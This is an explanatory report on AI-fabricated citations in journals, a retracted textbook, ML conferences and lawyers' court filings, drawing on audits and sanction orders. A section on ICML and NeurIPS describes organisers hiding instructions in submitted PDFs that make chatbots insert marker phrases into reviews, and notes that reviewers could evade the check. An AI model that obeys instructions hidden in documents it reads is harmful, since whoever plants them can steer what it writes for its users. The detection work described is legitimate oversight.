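In some cases there may have been no honest reviewer. In May 2026 the *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted an article whose only author, a high-school student, had used generative AI to find and understand sources and had not checked the references. 李 and 梅 report that the retraction notice also mentioned evidence of manipulated peer review, and that the journal declined to elaborate. Topaz's team found patterns typical of paper mills, including one pair of authors whose 11 papers in the same surgical journal contained 15 invented references. If the reviewers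 were fake or complicit, the surviving citations are not evidence of how carefully genuine referees read.

Author declarations are not much better evidence. Cabanac learned from Google Scholar that a paper in the *International Dental Journal* had cited him. The reference was a garbled citation of one of his preprints, with *Nature* as the journal and a DOI that did not lead to his work. A co-author told Naddaf and Quill that ChatGPT had helped to identify references, "which were all independently reviewed and verified", and that this one had slipped in during drafting. Both statements may be sincere. The co-authors probably checked an earlier version of the list but not the published one.

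### Why a quick check is not enough

In Topaz's audit, 2,564 of the 2,810 affected papers (91%) had only one or two invented citations. If one of a paper's 51 references is invented, a referee who checks three at random has about a 6% chance of finding it. Spot checks therefore tend to catch only the papers with many invented citations.

Software could look up every reference, and Topaz's team wants publishers to run it before peer review. The free tools are not yet accurate enough to use without human checks. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five of them on 104 references that they had checked by hand, 33 of which were invented or otherwise faulty. The most sensitive tool, RefChecker, caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 good references. HalluCiteChecker wrongly flagged only 20 but missed 15 of the faulty ones. The references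 came from only three documents, too few for the exact rates to be reliable, and commercial tools may do better.

Someone has to check every false alarm, and at RefChecker's rate an ordinary biomedical paper would produce about 25 warnings about valid references. An editor with dozens of papers waiting would soon be tempted to dismiss the warnings without looking. If they did, the journal would have added another layer of nominal review. Johnston's approach works because she follows up the flags by hand and is willing to reject a quarter of what she receives.

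### What publishers do afterwards

When Topaz's team did its audit in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, according to Columbia Nursing. As with the leaked phrases, many of the papers were recent and their publishers may not have known about the problem.

Some invented citations stay in print even after the journal has learned of them. In November 2025, Springer Nature's *DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences* published a paper that cited a nonexistent *Nature* article by Ivan Oransky, a cofounder of Retraction Watch. The site mentioned the reference in its coverage of Topaz's audit the following May. Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026) reports that the journal had still not changed the article in November 2026. A publisher can confirm within minutes that a *Nature* article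 does not exist, especially when the supposed author says he never wrote it. Deciding what to do about the rest of the paper takes longer, but a year is hard to justify, and the journal could have attached a warning in the meantime.

Taylor & Francis acted faster in a more embarrassing case. In May 2026 the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* published an editorial on attacks on academic freedom, written by its own editors, with several fake references. The publisher retracted it that November after the editors could not explain how the references got there, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references* (2026). Because the editors wrote the piece themselves, it lacked the check that most papers get from having an editor as at least a second reader.

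### Retraction or correction

Editors and researchers disagree about what should happen to a paper with an invented citation. In a commentary published with Topaz's letter, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of *JAMA* and *JAMA Pediatrics*, argue for retraction. They write that authors take responsibility for a paper's entire content, and that retractions might make other authors check their references more carefully.

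David Resnik, a research-integrity specialist at the US National Institutes of Health, told Retraction Watch that the decision should depend on the citation's role in the paper. Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research ethics at Northwestern University, have proposed treating an invented reference as research misconduct when references serve as the data, as they can in a review article or a study of citation patterns. An invented source for a passing remark in an introduction does much less harm, but Hosseini still wants a public correction in such cases.

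Topaz largely sides with Resnik. He would retract papers whose conclusions rest on invented sources, such as one on urinary surgery in which 18 of the 30 references his team checked were fabricated. He told Retraction Watch that correction "may be more proportionate than retraction" for papers with one or two incidental fabricated references, since many of these are probably honest mistakes by authors who did not verify a tool's output. Renee Hoch, head of publication ethics at PLOS, similarly notes that the word "misconduct" implies intent. A publisher usually cannot establish intent from a reference list.

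Automatic retraction would also mean withdrawing more than 110,000 publications from 2025 alone, if *Nature*'s extrapolation is roughly right. That is well above the number of retractions from all years in the Retraction Watch database. Publishers have dealt with fewer than 2% of the papers in Topaz's audit, so they are unlikely to manage retractions on that scale. The deterrent Bauchner and Rivara hope for depends at least as much on how often publishers act as on how severe the penalty is.

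On the other hand, correcting only the invented reference is too lenient, because it is a reason to doubt that anyone opened the other sources. Zhao and colleagues found that even the real references in affected papers skew towards prominent authors, as the invented ones do, which suggests that a chatbot chose many of the real ones too. Before a journal issues a correction, somebody should check the whole reference list against the text, as the *PLOS ONE* editors did after finding a button label in a bibliography. Similarly, Chris Graf, who heads research integrity at Springer Nature, says the publisher corrects a paper if the authors can document what went wrong, for example with a translation tool, and show that the rest is reliable. More often, he told Naddaf and Quill, invented references reflect broader problems with the content.

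### Springer Nature's machine learning textbook

Springer Nature published *Mastering Machine Learning: From Basics to Advanced* in April 2025 and sold the ebook for $169. After a tip from a reader, Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature book on machine learning is full of made-up citations* reported on 18 of the book's 46 citations. Two-thirds of the 18 did not exist or contained substantial errors. Three researchers cited in the book confirmed that the works attributed to them were fake or seriously misdescribed.

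The publisher decided to retract the book within two weeks of that report. By 26 June readers had accessed it 3,782 times, and at least one university library had catalogued it. Yung En Chee, an ecologist at the University of Melbourne, asked her library on 2 July to suspend access or seek an explanation, and the library removed the book by 14 July, according to Retraction Watch. For a time the publisher's page for the book showed only an error message, because the company was retypesetting the book with a retraction note.

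Springer Nature's investigation found more problems with the references than the journalists had. In the retraction notice, quoted in Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature retracts book with fake citations* (2025), the publisher lists 25 of the 46 references as unverifiable and says that it and the series editor no longer have confidence in the book. The author had not stated whether he agreed with the retraction and did not respond to Retraction Watch. Tim Kersjes, who handles such cases for the publisher, had said it was reviewing the matter to "understand what went wrong". The quoted part of the notice does not explain how the book passed review.

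Of this book's 46 references, 25 were bad, so anyone who looked up three at random had a better than 90% chance of finding at least one bad reference. The tip came from a reader, so it appears that the publisher either didn't check the references or didn't act on the result.

According to Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature to start issuing expressions of concern for books* (2026), industry practice has been for a book's reviewer to read only the proposal and one chapter. A reviewer who does this is not negligent, even if every other chapter is full of invented sources. But a buyer who sees an academic publisher's name on a $169 textbook will probably assume that somebody there read all of it.

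Springer Nature has begun to change the process. Svetlana Kleiner, one of its research-integrity advisers, said in 2026 that the company was "moving away from systems based on trust" and considering stronger peer review for books. It will also publish expressions of concern while it investigates. The company, which publishes about 14,500 books a year, opened 124 investigations into books in 2022 and between 207 and 217 in each of the next three years, for many kinds of problem besides AI. Stephanie Kinnan, a council member of the Committee on Publication Ethics, expects that publishers will have to review each chapter much as journals review articles. That would be better than reading one chapter, but the bioRxiv comparison suggests that it would miss most invented citations unless somebody also looked up the references.

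## Machine learning conferences: invented citations and chatbot-written reviews

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at annual conferences. Thousands of papers arrive by the same deadline, and volunteer reviewers, many of whom have submitted papers of their own, assess them within a few weeks. Area chairs each oversee a batch of papers. Programme chairs run the whole selection and can desk-reject a paper, which means turning it down for breaking a rule, whatever its scientific merit. Many of these people study language models professionally, so invented citations would be rare at these conferences if knowing how chatbots fail were enough to make people check their output.

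Invented citations were rare in 2024 but not in 2025. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined all 17,842 papers from both years of ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. Software extracted about 740,000 references. The researchers kept those that mentioned arXiv or one of the field's conferences, searched four databases for the titles, and flagged any title without a close match. This left 4,104 candidates in 2,950 papers. They checked these by hand, moving on to the next paper after finding one invented citation.

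At least one invented citation appeared in 20 papers from 2024 (0.28%) and 275 from 2025 (2.59%). EMNLP, the last of the 2025 conferences, had the highest rate, 3.7%, and most of its affected papers were in the main proceedings or the companion series Findings, not in workshops. These are minimum figures, because the method skipped most references to works published elsewhere and gave authors the benefit of the doubt. The hand check confirmed an invented citation in only a tenth of the 2,950 papers flagged by the software, so relying on the software alone would have cast suspicion wrongly on nine papers for every one with a real problem.

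Expertise in language models does not seem to have helped much. At EMNLP 2025, the areas with higher proportions of affected papers included AI agents and the efficiency, safety and alignment of large language models. Sakai and colleagues suggest that new areas like these struggle to find qualified reviewers. The pattern would be explained equally well if authors in these areas used chatbots more.

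Reviewers may still have kept out some of the worst cases. Sakai and colleagues ran their software on the 2025 submissions whose authors had agreed to make them public, about one in six. They did not check the results by hand, so the most useful group is papers with four or more citations flagged as possibly invented, because about three-quarters of such papers in the published set did contain an invented citation. These papers made up 1.4% of the public submissions but at most 0.7% of published papers, even if every such published paper dated from 2025. A submission with many doubtful references therefore seems to have had at most about half the usual chance of publication. As with journals, reviewers may have rejected these papers for other faults without looking at the references.

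### Other conferences

Supercomputing conferences give a cleaner comparison with the years before chatbots. In *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026) checked the 2021 and 2025 proceedings of four of these conferences with non-AI software, then checked each flagged reference by hand. They ignored typos and looked for titles that did not exist at the cited location. They found none in 2021 and 38 in 2025, spread across 13 of 353 papers. In one of those papers, more than half the references were bad.

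All four conferences required authors to acknowledge AI use, but none of the papers acknowledged using it to generate citations. One paper, whose authors had declared using AI only for grammatical edits, cited a real work with a web address ending in a tag that ChatGPT adds to its links. The tag suggests that the declaration was incomplete, but it is a milder artifact than an invented citation because the cited work exists and the authors may well have read it.

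Bienz and colleagues also traced one missing article to ResearchGate, a site where anyone can create a profile and upload a paper. The document there had the right title, but its figures were empty and it had bulleted lists in place of paragraphs. Somebody uploaded it on the day of the conference's submission deadline, and the same profile has since added about 40 similar papers. A reviewer who searched for the title might have found this document and accepted the citation.

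In computing education, the numbers are smaller but rising. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027), released in September 2026 ahead of its conference, counted a reference as invented only if repeated searches failed and some detail was provably false, such as an impossible page range. It found 3 invented references at the field's main symposium in 2025 and 17 in 2026, which appeared in 2.3% of that year's papers. The study also shows how easily an automated check can attribute an error to the wrong person. Of 828 references whose author lists seemed not to match the publisher's records, 229 were correct in the paper, and the mistake was in the publisher's data.

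At NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, the estimates differ more. GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, listed 100 invented citations in 53 of the papers accepted in 2025, about 1% of the total. For *Is This the Real Life?*, Stringhini and Blackburn (2026) ran their own tool on 50 of these papers and checked the results by hand. They confirmed 71 of the 100 citations and found another 26 already corrected in the proceedings. Their tool misread the other three. They also found 36 that GPTZero had missed, so its list was far from complete even for the papers it covered.

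In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) give a much higher estimate, that roughly one in twenty papers at NeurIPS and at USENIX Security, a computer security conference, had at least two likely invented references in 2025. Some award-winning papers had them too. The estimate includes real works cited with badly wrong author lists, and it depends on RefChecker, the tool that wrongly flagged half of the good references in Badalova and Mayr's small test. However, Russinovich and colleagues count only the most serious mismatches. The true share for NeurIPS is probably between 1% and 5%.

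| Study | Papers | Share affected | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakai and colleagues | EMNLP 2025 | 3.7% | No such work, or at least two key details wrong |
| Bienz and colleagues | Four supercomputing conferences, 2025 | 3.7% | Title does not exist at the cited location |
| Denny and colleagues | Main computing education symposium, 2026 | 2.3% | No record of the work, and provably false details |
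| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS and USENIX Security, 2025 | About 5% | Two or more missing works or badly wrong author lists |

These rates are at least as high as the one in 60 that *Nature*'s journalists found across five large publishers. The definitions differ too much to rank the fields, but machine learning researchers did no better than other researchers.

### What happened when ICLR screened its submissions

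The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) received about 19,500 valid submissions for 2026. In late 2025 GPTZero scanned 300 of them and published a list of 50 that each contained at least one confirmed invented citation. The reviewers had missed these citations, and some of the papers had average ratings of 8 out of 10 and would almost certainly have been accepted. ICLR then hired GPTZero to check submissions during peer review, according to Fortune (2026).

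Naddaf and Quill report that GPTZero screened more than 700,000 citations in ICLR 2026 submissions and flagged 9,000 for people to check. The programme chairs told them that around 1,000 manuscripts contained flagged citations. That is about 5% of submissions, whereas GPTZero had found invented citations in 17% of the first 300 submissions it scanned. Those 300 were evidently not a typical sample, and applying the 17% rate to the whole conference would have given an estimate of more than 3,000 affected papers.

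The software extracted each reference and searched for it in bibliographic databases and on the web. It could show that a reference had no match, but not why. In their retrospective, ICLR's programme chairs say the software raised many false alarms, for example when authors had translated the title of a foreign-language paper into English. People therefore had to decide whether the cited work existed and, if it did, whether the errors were bad enough to count. An area chair checked the flagged references first, then the programme chairs rechecked them all. At least three people reviewed each flagged paper. The chairs desk-rejected every paper with a confirmed case and let the authors appeal.

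This review was substantive and affordable. Russinovich and colleagues put the cost of an automated scan at about 4 cents per paper, which would come to roughly $800 for all of ICLR. The main expense is the time of the people who follow up, which the software kept manageable by narrowing 700,000 references to 9,000.

The chairs declined to tell Naddaf and Quill how many papers they rejected for invented citations. The chairs' retrospective gives 779 desk rejections for all causes, so at most 779 were for invented citations. But authors withdrew another 5,042 submissions, some perhaps because they knew the chairs would find invented citations.

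Stringhini and Blackburn ran their tool as programme chairs of two smaller conferences. They found invented references in 8 of 408 submissions to ACSAC, a security conference, and in 11 of 298 submissions to one round of ICWSM, which covers social media research. One invented reference was so plausible that the chair named as its author had to check their own publications to be sure they had not written it.

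ACL provides the best evidence of what reviewers miss without help from software. According to a statement by the ACL 2026 programme chairs, reviewers identified many non-existent references, and the chairs desk-rejected the papers containing them. The chairs then ran an automated system on the final versions of accepted papers, and experts reviewed every flag. This check found over 100 more papers that cited non-existent works. The chairs used the system at that stage partly because the papers no longer had to stay anonymous. The statement does not say how many papers the reviewers caught, so their catch rate cannot be calculated.

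### Marked papers at ICML

Like authors, reviewers use chatbots, and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) devised a way to detect some of that use. For 2026 it had two policies. Policy A banned any use of LLMs in reviewing. Policy B let reviewers use them to understand a paper and to polish the wording of a review. The chairs assigned Policy A only to reviewers who had chosen it or had said they would accept either. Under both policies, reviewers were responsible for everything in their reviews, according to ICML's *Intro LLM Policy*.

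*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers enforced the ban. They made a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They then added an instruction to the PDF, invisible to human readers, telling any language model to include both phrases in its review. If a reviewer uploaded the PDF to a chatbot and pasted the answer into the review form, the review would usually contain the phrases. A person then read each flagged review, in case the reviewer was only pointing out the hidden text.

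The organisers caught and deleted 795 reviews by 506 Policy A reviewers, by their count about 1% of all reviews. For 51 people, more than half of their reviews contained the phrases, so the organisers deleted all their reviews and removed them from the reviewer pool. ICML requires some authors to review in return for having their own papers considered, and 398 of the 506 were reviewing on that basis. The organisers desk-rejected the 497 papers attached to them, about 2% of submissions. This also punished co-authors who may have known nothing about the reviews.

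This is an unusual seeded test because the organisers planted an instruction instead of a mistake and counted how many reviews followed it. They marked every submission, so any Policy A review could reveal a violation, even if nobody had reason to suspect it. Authors' scattered complaints about machine-written reviews cannot provide a rate, because nobody knows how many similar reviews went unnoticed.

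The 1% figure understates the violation rate under Policy A, because the total includes Policy B reviews, none of which could count as violations. If half of all reviews came under Policy A, the rate among them would be about 2%. Agarwal and colleagues do not give the actual split.

False accusations are very unlikely. The chance of drawing any particular pair of phrases was less than one in ten billion, and Agarwal and colleagues calculate a 0.0001 probability that they wrongly flagged even one Policy A review. Missed cases are a much bigger problem. Most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time in tests before the deadline, but reviewers could avoid detection by rewriting the answer or removing the hidden text, and the method was public for almost the whole review period. The organisers think they may have caught only the most careless violators.

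An anonymous survey after the conference supports this. Dudík (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, reports that 22.5% of the Policy A reviewers who responded admitted using an LLM. The 506 people caught were about 3% of ICML's 17,000 reviewers, or 6% of the Policy A group if it included half of all reviewers. On that assumption, the hidden phrases exposed roughly a quarter of the rule-breakers. This estimate is crude because only 1,486 reviewers answered the survey, and some of those who admitted using an LLM may only have asked it to tidy a sentence, which the test was not designed to detect. Under the permissive Policy B, 36.5% of respondents also reported at least one disallowed use.

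The organisers also randomised the policy for some papers and reviewers. Dudík found that the policy made almost no difference to scores, reviewers' confidence or final decisions, although reviews under Policy B were 5.5–7% longer. The experiment compared two policies rather than chatbot use with non-use, and many reviewers broke the stricter policy, which would shrink any real difference between the groups. The result therefore doesn't show that chatbots do no harm to reviewing.

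It is also unclear how many of the 795 reviews were nominal. Agarwal and colleagues say they make no judgement about the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions. A reviewer could have read a paper closely, formed an opinion and asked a chatbot to write it up. The two planted phrases show that the reviewer passed on the chatbot's wording, but even a careful reviewer might have left them in if they sounded natural. The 51 reviewers with the phrases in more than half of their reviews are the most likely to have handed the whole job to a chatbot.

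### The same method at NeurIPS

NeurIPS repeated the test in 2026. Its rules forbid reviewers to upload papers to a chatbot, because the papers are confidential, but allow them to use one for background research. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that the organisers hid instructions for chatbots to use phrases such as "The claims of the paper". The organisers told the magazine that discussing the details would make the method less effective, and gave no count of violations.

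The NeurIPS version may be less reliable than ICML's. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed. If the organisers used the same phrases for every paper, and any reviewer might write those phrases, an honest review could match by accident. ICML avoided this by drawing a different random pair of phrases for each paper. A person would have to read any matching NeurIPS review carefully before accusing its author.

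The hidden text also misled an honest reviewer. Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, converts PDFs to Word documents when he reviews, which made some of the prompts visible. When he found one in a paper, he assumed its authors had planted it to win a favourable review, and he initially rejected the paper. He changed his mind after finding a prompt in a second paper. The organisers say they have told reviewers who contact them not to penalise the papers, but a reviewer who never asks could still do so. Auer also objects that the method treats reviewers as suspects. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, told The Transmitter that researchers there had given it "overwhelming support" because they were tired of reviews pasted from chatbots.

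NeurIPS set stricter rules for position papers, which argue for a point of view. Authors must attest that people substantially wrote the paper, and reviewers must commit to not using AI to write their reviews. The ICML results suggest that some reviewers will use AI anyway, since all 506 reviewers caught there had agreed not to use an LLM.

### How many ICLR reviews a chatbot wrote

The best-known estimate of chatbot-written reviews comes from Pangram, a company that makes an AI text detector. According to daily.dev's summary of a report in *Nature*, Pangram scanned 75,800 reviews of ICLR 2026 submissions and classed 21%, or about 16,000, as fully AI-generated. It found signs of AI use in more than half.

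The main check on the detector's accuracy is a similar test on reviews from ICLR 2022, which were written before ChatGPT existed. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that the detector labelled nearly all of them fully human-written. It must therefore wrongly flag far fewer than 21% of ordinary human reviews, so false alarms cannot explain most of the result. But this check does not measure how often the detector mislabels reviews that a person drafted and a chatbot rewrote, or how many chatbot-written reviews it missed.

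The 21% also doesn't measure rule-breaking, because ICLR let reviewers use LLMs if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the output. Its chairs ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs which reviews both detectors had labelled entirely machine-written. According to ICLR's retrospective, the chairs did not want to penalise reviewers whose judgements were sound, so they asked area chairs to treat the label as one aspect of a review's quality. This is sensible, but it relies on area chairs being willing to read thousands of doubtful reviews closely.

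ICML's 1% and ICLR's 21% are compatible. ICML counted only people who had agreed to a complete ban on LLM use and then pasted in a chatbot's answer with the phrases still in it. Pangram's detector analyzed the style of every review at ICLR, which allowed LLM use. ICML's method gives much stronger evidence that particular people broke a rule. Pangram's figure better indicates how much reviewing text now comes from chatbots, though neither number measures how many reviewers failed to read the paper.

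### Rejections and bans

Researchers disagree about how severely to treat an invented citation. Stringhini and Blackburn regard it as misconduct and want chairs to reject the paper. They argue that letting authors replace the reference is not enough, because the claim the chatbot attached to it stays in the text. Sakai and colleagues oppose immediate penalties. They point out that authors can copy a false entry from Google Scholar or a reference manager without using a chatbot, and they would rather give authors a tool to check their references before submission. *HalluCitation Matters* appeared at ACL 2026, whose chairs took the harsher view and rejected 100 or more papers that they had already accepted. The chairs later announced that the papers would have to go through normal resubmission.

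Copying from Google Scholar explains where a false entry came from, but not why the author never opened the source. The timing of ACL's check is easier to criticise, because reviewers and area chairs had already spent months on papers that the chairs then threw out. ICLR's chairs screened papers before making their decisions.

arXiv's one-year ban goes further, because it penalises the author rather than the paper. *Nature*'s headline about it, as Badalova and Mayr cite it, specifically mentions researchers who use hallucinated references. A ban affects everything an author wants to post that year, including work with no defects. It is a stronger deterrent than losing one paper, but only if arXiv finds the violations. Before the ban, nearly four-fifths of invented citations were getting past its moderators. Unless arXiv screens reference lists as ICLR did, it will mostly ban people whose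 mistakes happen to attract a reader's attention.

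## Lawyers sanctioned for filing invented citations

A US federal judge can make a lawyer swear to what he or she read before filing, a power no journal has over its referees. Sanction orders are therefore the most detailed public record of how people with a clear duty to check came to approve material a chatbot had invented.

The duty comes from Rule 11, under which a lawyer's signature on a filing certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, the lawyer has grounds to believe its legal claims are supported by existing law or a serious argument for changing it. The certification also covers "later advocating" a filing, so a lawyer who keeps defending a brief after an opponent has questioned it certifies it again. Castel notes in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023), the decision in the best-known case, that being wrong about the law is not in itself a violation. But an invented case is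 much harder to excuse than a misreading of a real one.

Rule 11 limits a penalty to what is needed to deter the lawyer and others from doing the same, and it normally makes the law firm share responsibility. Judges can also punish bad faith under their inherent power. In either case, the lawyers often explain themselves in sworn declarations or testimony.

### Charlotin's database

Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, maintains the most widely used list of these cases, *AI Hallucination Cases*. He includes a decision if the court found or implied that a party relied on material invented by generative AI and discussed the AI use in more than a passing remark. An opponent's allegation is not enough, although he includes some decisions that leave the use of AI unconfirmed. He doesn't try to cover every fake citation. An entry may record a fine, a warning, an order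 to explain or no consequence, so the total is not a count of sanctions.

Charlotin's database had 116 cases in May 2025 (Willison, *AI Hallucination Cases*, 2025) and 712 by late December (Bloomberg Law, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025). In autumn 2026 it had 2,203, of which 1,264 were from 2026 (Demir, *Commit or Abstain?*, 2026). Some of this growth comes from Charlotin's work in finding cases. The autumn total includes 939 cases from before 2026, 227 more than the whole database had in late December 2025, and nearly all of those 227 must be older decisions he added later.

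In 933 of the 2,203 matters, a party cited a real authority for a claim that the authority did not support. Wiki Education found the same defect in many Wikipedia articles.

Most of the people in the database are not lawyers. Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, an article for the Maryland State Bar Association, breaks down the US entries as of 27 July 2026. There were 11 from 2023 and 37 from 2024, then far more:

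| | 2025 | 2026, to 27 July |
|---|---|---|
| All US entries | 524 | 668 |
| People representing themselves | 308 | 405 |
| Lawyers | 208 | 256 |
| Entries with a monetary sanction | 97 | 58 |
| Entries with a disciplinary referral | 59 | 21 |

People who represent themselves are also bound by Rule 11, but their mistakes are weak evidence about professional oversight. They have no legal training and no colleague to review the draft. They also tend to lack access to commercial legal databases, as Liu, Stammbach and Henderson point out in *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026). Some don't seem to understand what checking involves. Charlotin lists a plaintiff in Indiana who got permission to file a "Case Law Verification Index", which contained more invented material. The lawyers' cases matter more here because a lawyer's signature is supposed to mean that a competent person checked the citations.

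Even for lawyers, the consequences are often slight. Of 50 entries from two weeks in November 2025, 19 involved lawyers. Only three of those 19 list a fine or costs order, and five list no consequence. The orders that attract press coverage are therefore harsher than usual, and also much more informative.

### *Mata v. Avianca*: a signature for a colleague

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a serving cart, and Avianca argued that he had sued too late. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, was not admitted to practise in the federal court that had taken over the case, so Peter LoDuca, a colleague of more than 25 years, signed what Schwartz wrote.

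On 1 March 2023 LoDuca filed Schwartz's response under penalty of perjury. He later testified that he had read it for "flow" and large grammatical errors. He had not opened any of the cases or asked Schwartz about the research. His reading might have caught a stray chatbot phrase, but it was only a nominal check of the law.

Schwartz had looked for some of the cases, which makes his conduct harder to defend. His firm's research service gave limited access to federal decisions, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he took for a "super search engine". He found two of ChatGPT's cases through the research service, but could not find *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, a supposed appeals court decision. He told the judge, P. Kevin Castel, that he had thought it might be unpublished or difficult to obtain. Castel could not determine whether Schwartz searched for it before the first filing, but Schwartz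 had already failed to find it, and ignored that result, when he prepared a copy of the supposed decision for the court.

Avianca's lawyers reported on 15 March that they could not find most of the cases. LoDuca forwarded their reply to Schwartz without reading it. Castel could not find them either, and in April he ordered LoDuca to produce copies. Schwartz assembled excerpts that ChatGPT had written, and LoDuca looked over the covering affidavit and signed it. *Varghese* should have alarmed them both, because it began with one plaintiff's claim over a death and then switched to a different plaintiff who had missed a flight. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish".

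The lawyers first admitted the truth on 25 May. Castel found that both had acted in bad faith, partly because LoDuca had falsely claimed to be on vacation when he asked for more time. He fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000. ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K* reports that they also had to write to each judge ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion. Castel wrote that the record would look "quite different" if they had admitted the truth in March. He punished the cover-up at least as much as the failure to check citations, although the case became famous as a warning to check them.

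Castel attached the fake *Varghese* opinion to his order with a watermark warning people not to cite it. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis, the two main US legal databases, imported the opinion's text and created links for the citations inside it. They fixed this within days, but until then a lawyer who searched for *Varghese* could have found the text and mistaken it for a real decision.

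### *Lacey v. State Farm*: two firms that relied on each other

Two years later, lawyers at two larger firms filed invented citations in an insurance dispute. Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge serving as special master for disagreements over documents, had asked for a short supplemental brief. His order and the lawyers' sworn declarations, both in the records of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025), show how the brief passed from one person to the next.

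Trent Copeland, a partner at Ellis George and the most senior lawyer on the team, was busy preparing for another trial. He used Google Gemini and two AI tools made for lawyers to compile an outline with case citations, and emailed it to K&L Gates on 9 April 2025 without mentioning AI. Keian Vahedy, an associate there, wrote the draft. He checked the cases he had found, but not the ones in the outline. He had once worked at Ellis George and believed that Copeland's citations were "already cite checked". Ryan Keech, a K&L Gates partner, gave high-level comments and did not review the citations.

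Copeland's firm then took over final preparation of the brief. Copeland signed it, assuming that somebody had checked the citations. Keech says he had "presumed, but did not specifically confirm" that the final stage would include such a check. Vahedy's review was the most careful of the three, but it was only partial. None of the three lawyers looked up the outline's citations, so having several reviewers did not help.

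The brief impressed Wilner, so he looked up the cases it relied on and found two authorities he could not verify. He emailed the lawyers, who replaced those two and sent a revised brief the same day. Vahedy thanked him by email for catching errors that they had "inadvertently included", but about half a dozen others remained in the revised brief. Keech explained that he had expected the problem to be limited to the two Wilner had mentioned.

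Wilner then ordered the lawyers to explain themselves. Within three days Copeland, Keech and Vahedy had each checked every citation, and they submitted closely matching lists of mistakes. About 9 of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist. The lawyers evidently had the skill to find these errors within days. Wilner thought resubmitting a defective brief without disclosing the use of AI was perhaps the worst part of the affair.

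K&L Gates barred its lawyers from using legal AI tools without training, and neither Keech nor Vahedy had access to them. But AI-generated research still reached them by email from another firm. Copeland had read the California bar's guidance on AI and knew he had to double-check AI output. A rule that lawyers check AI citations is of limited use to colleagues who don't know which citations came from AI. Checking every citation, whatever its origin, would have been safer.

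Wilner rejected the briefs, denied the plaintiff's request for documents and ordered the firms to pay $31,100, most of which covered his own fees. He did not penalise any lawyer individually, because he considered their apologies sincere.

### Firms whose lawyers ignored the rules

Butler Snow, the firm in *Johnson v. Dunn*, had taken more precautions than most. Legal AI Governance, a website that tracks such cases, reports that the firm adopted a written policy in June 2023 requiring approval for AI use and independent verification of the output. It also had an AI committee, according to EDRM's *When AI Policies Fail* (2025). ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers* reports that in May 2025 the firm's lawyers, defending a former head of Alabama's prisons, filed two motions with five case citations that ChatGPT had made up.

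The signature block of one motion in *Johnson v. Dunn* listed four lawyers, including one who had not formally appeared in the case. Matthew Reeves, a partner and assistant leader of the practice group, had used ChatGPT. According to a press account in the AI Incident Database, he said that he knew the limits on using AI and "did not comply with policy". He asked Judge Anna Manasco not to punish his colleagues, but she also held two of them responsible: William Cranford, who had helped with the drafting, and William Lunsford, who led the group.

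Having senior lawyers check juniors' work, as many firms do, would not have been enough here, because Reeves was himself a senior lawyer. LoDuca and Vahedy likewise accepted work from experienced lawyers they respected. Such trust is usually reasonable because good lawyers rarely invent cases, but it isn't reasonable when they pass on material from a chatbot.

The plaintiff's lawyers challenged the citations on 15 May, three days after the second motion. Law360's *Butler Snow Calls Bogus AI Citations An 'Isolated Event'* reports that the court then searched for the citations independently. Manasco removed the three lawyers from the case and referred them to bar regulators. They also had to disclose the order to their clients and to the judges and opposing lawyers in their other pending cases.

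She spared Butler Snow because it had "acted reasonably in its efforts to prevent this misconduct", according to another report in the AI Incident Database. That seems a fair judgement about blame. But the firm's policy apparently relied on lawyers to ask for approval, so a lawyer could ignore it and still file a motion. The firm could have required someone other than the drafters to open every cited case before filing.

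In April 2026 a much more prominent firm, Sullivan & Cromwell, had to apologise to a bankruptcy judge in New York. It too had rules on AI use that its people had not followed. AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle* quotes the apology letter, in which a partner, Andrew Dietderich, expressed "regret that this has occurred". An apology is weaker evidence than a sanction order because the firm chooses what to include and no judge has tested its account by questioning the people involved. Most of the lawyers caught work alone or in small firms, but this case still makes it difficult to blame the whole problem on a shortage of staff or money.

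### The Delaware order and the last-minute signature

In November 2026 a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had violated rules of professional conduct over a 2025 brief that cited AI-generated authorities. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports $3,000 sanctions against two of them. The third, who was not fined, was local counsel, a lawyer admitted in the district who files papers for lawyers from elsewhere. He said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for the errors.

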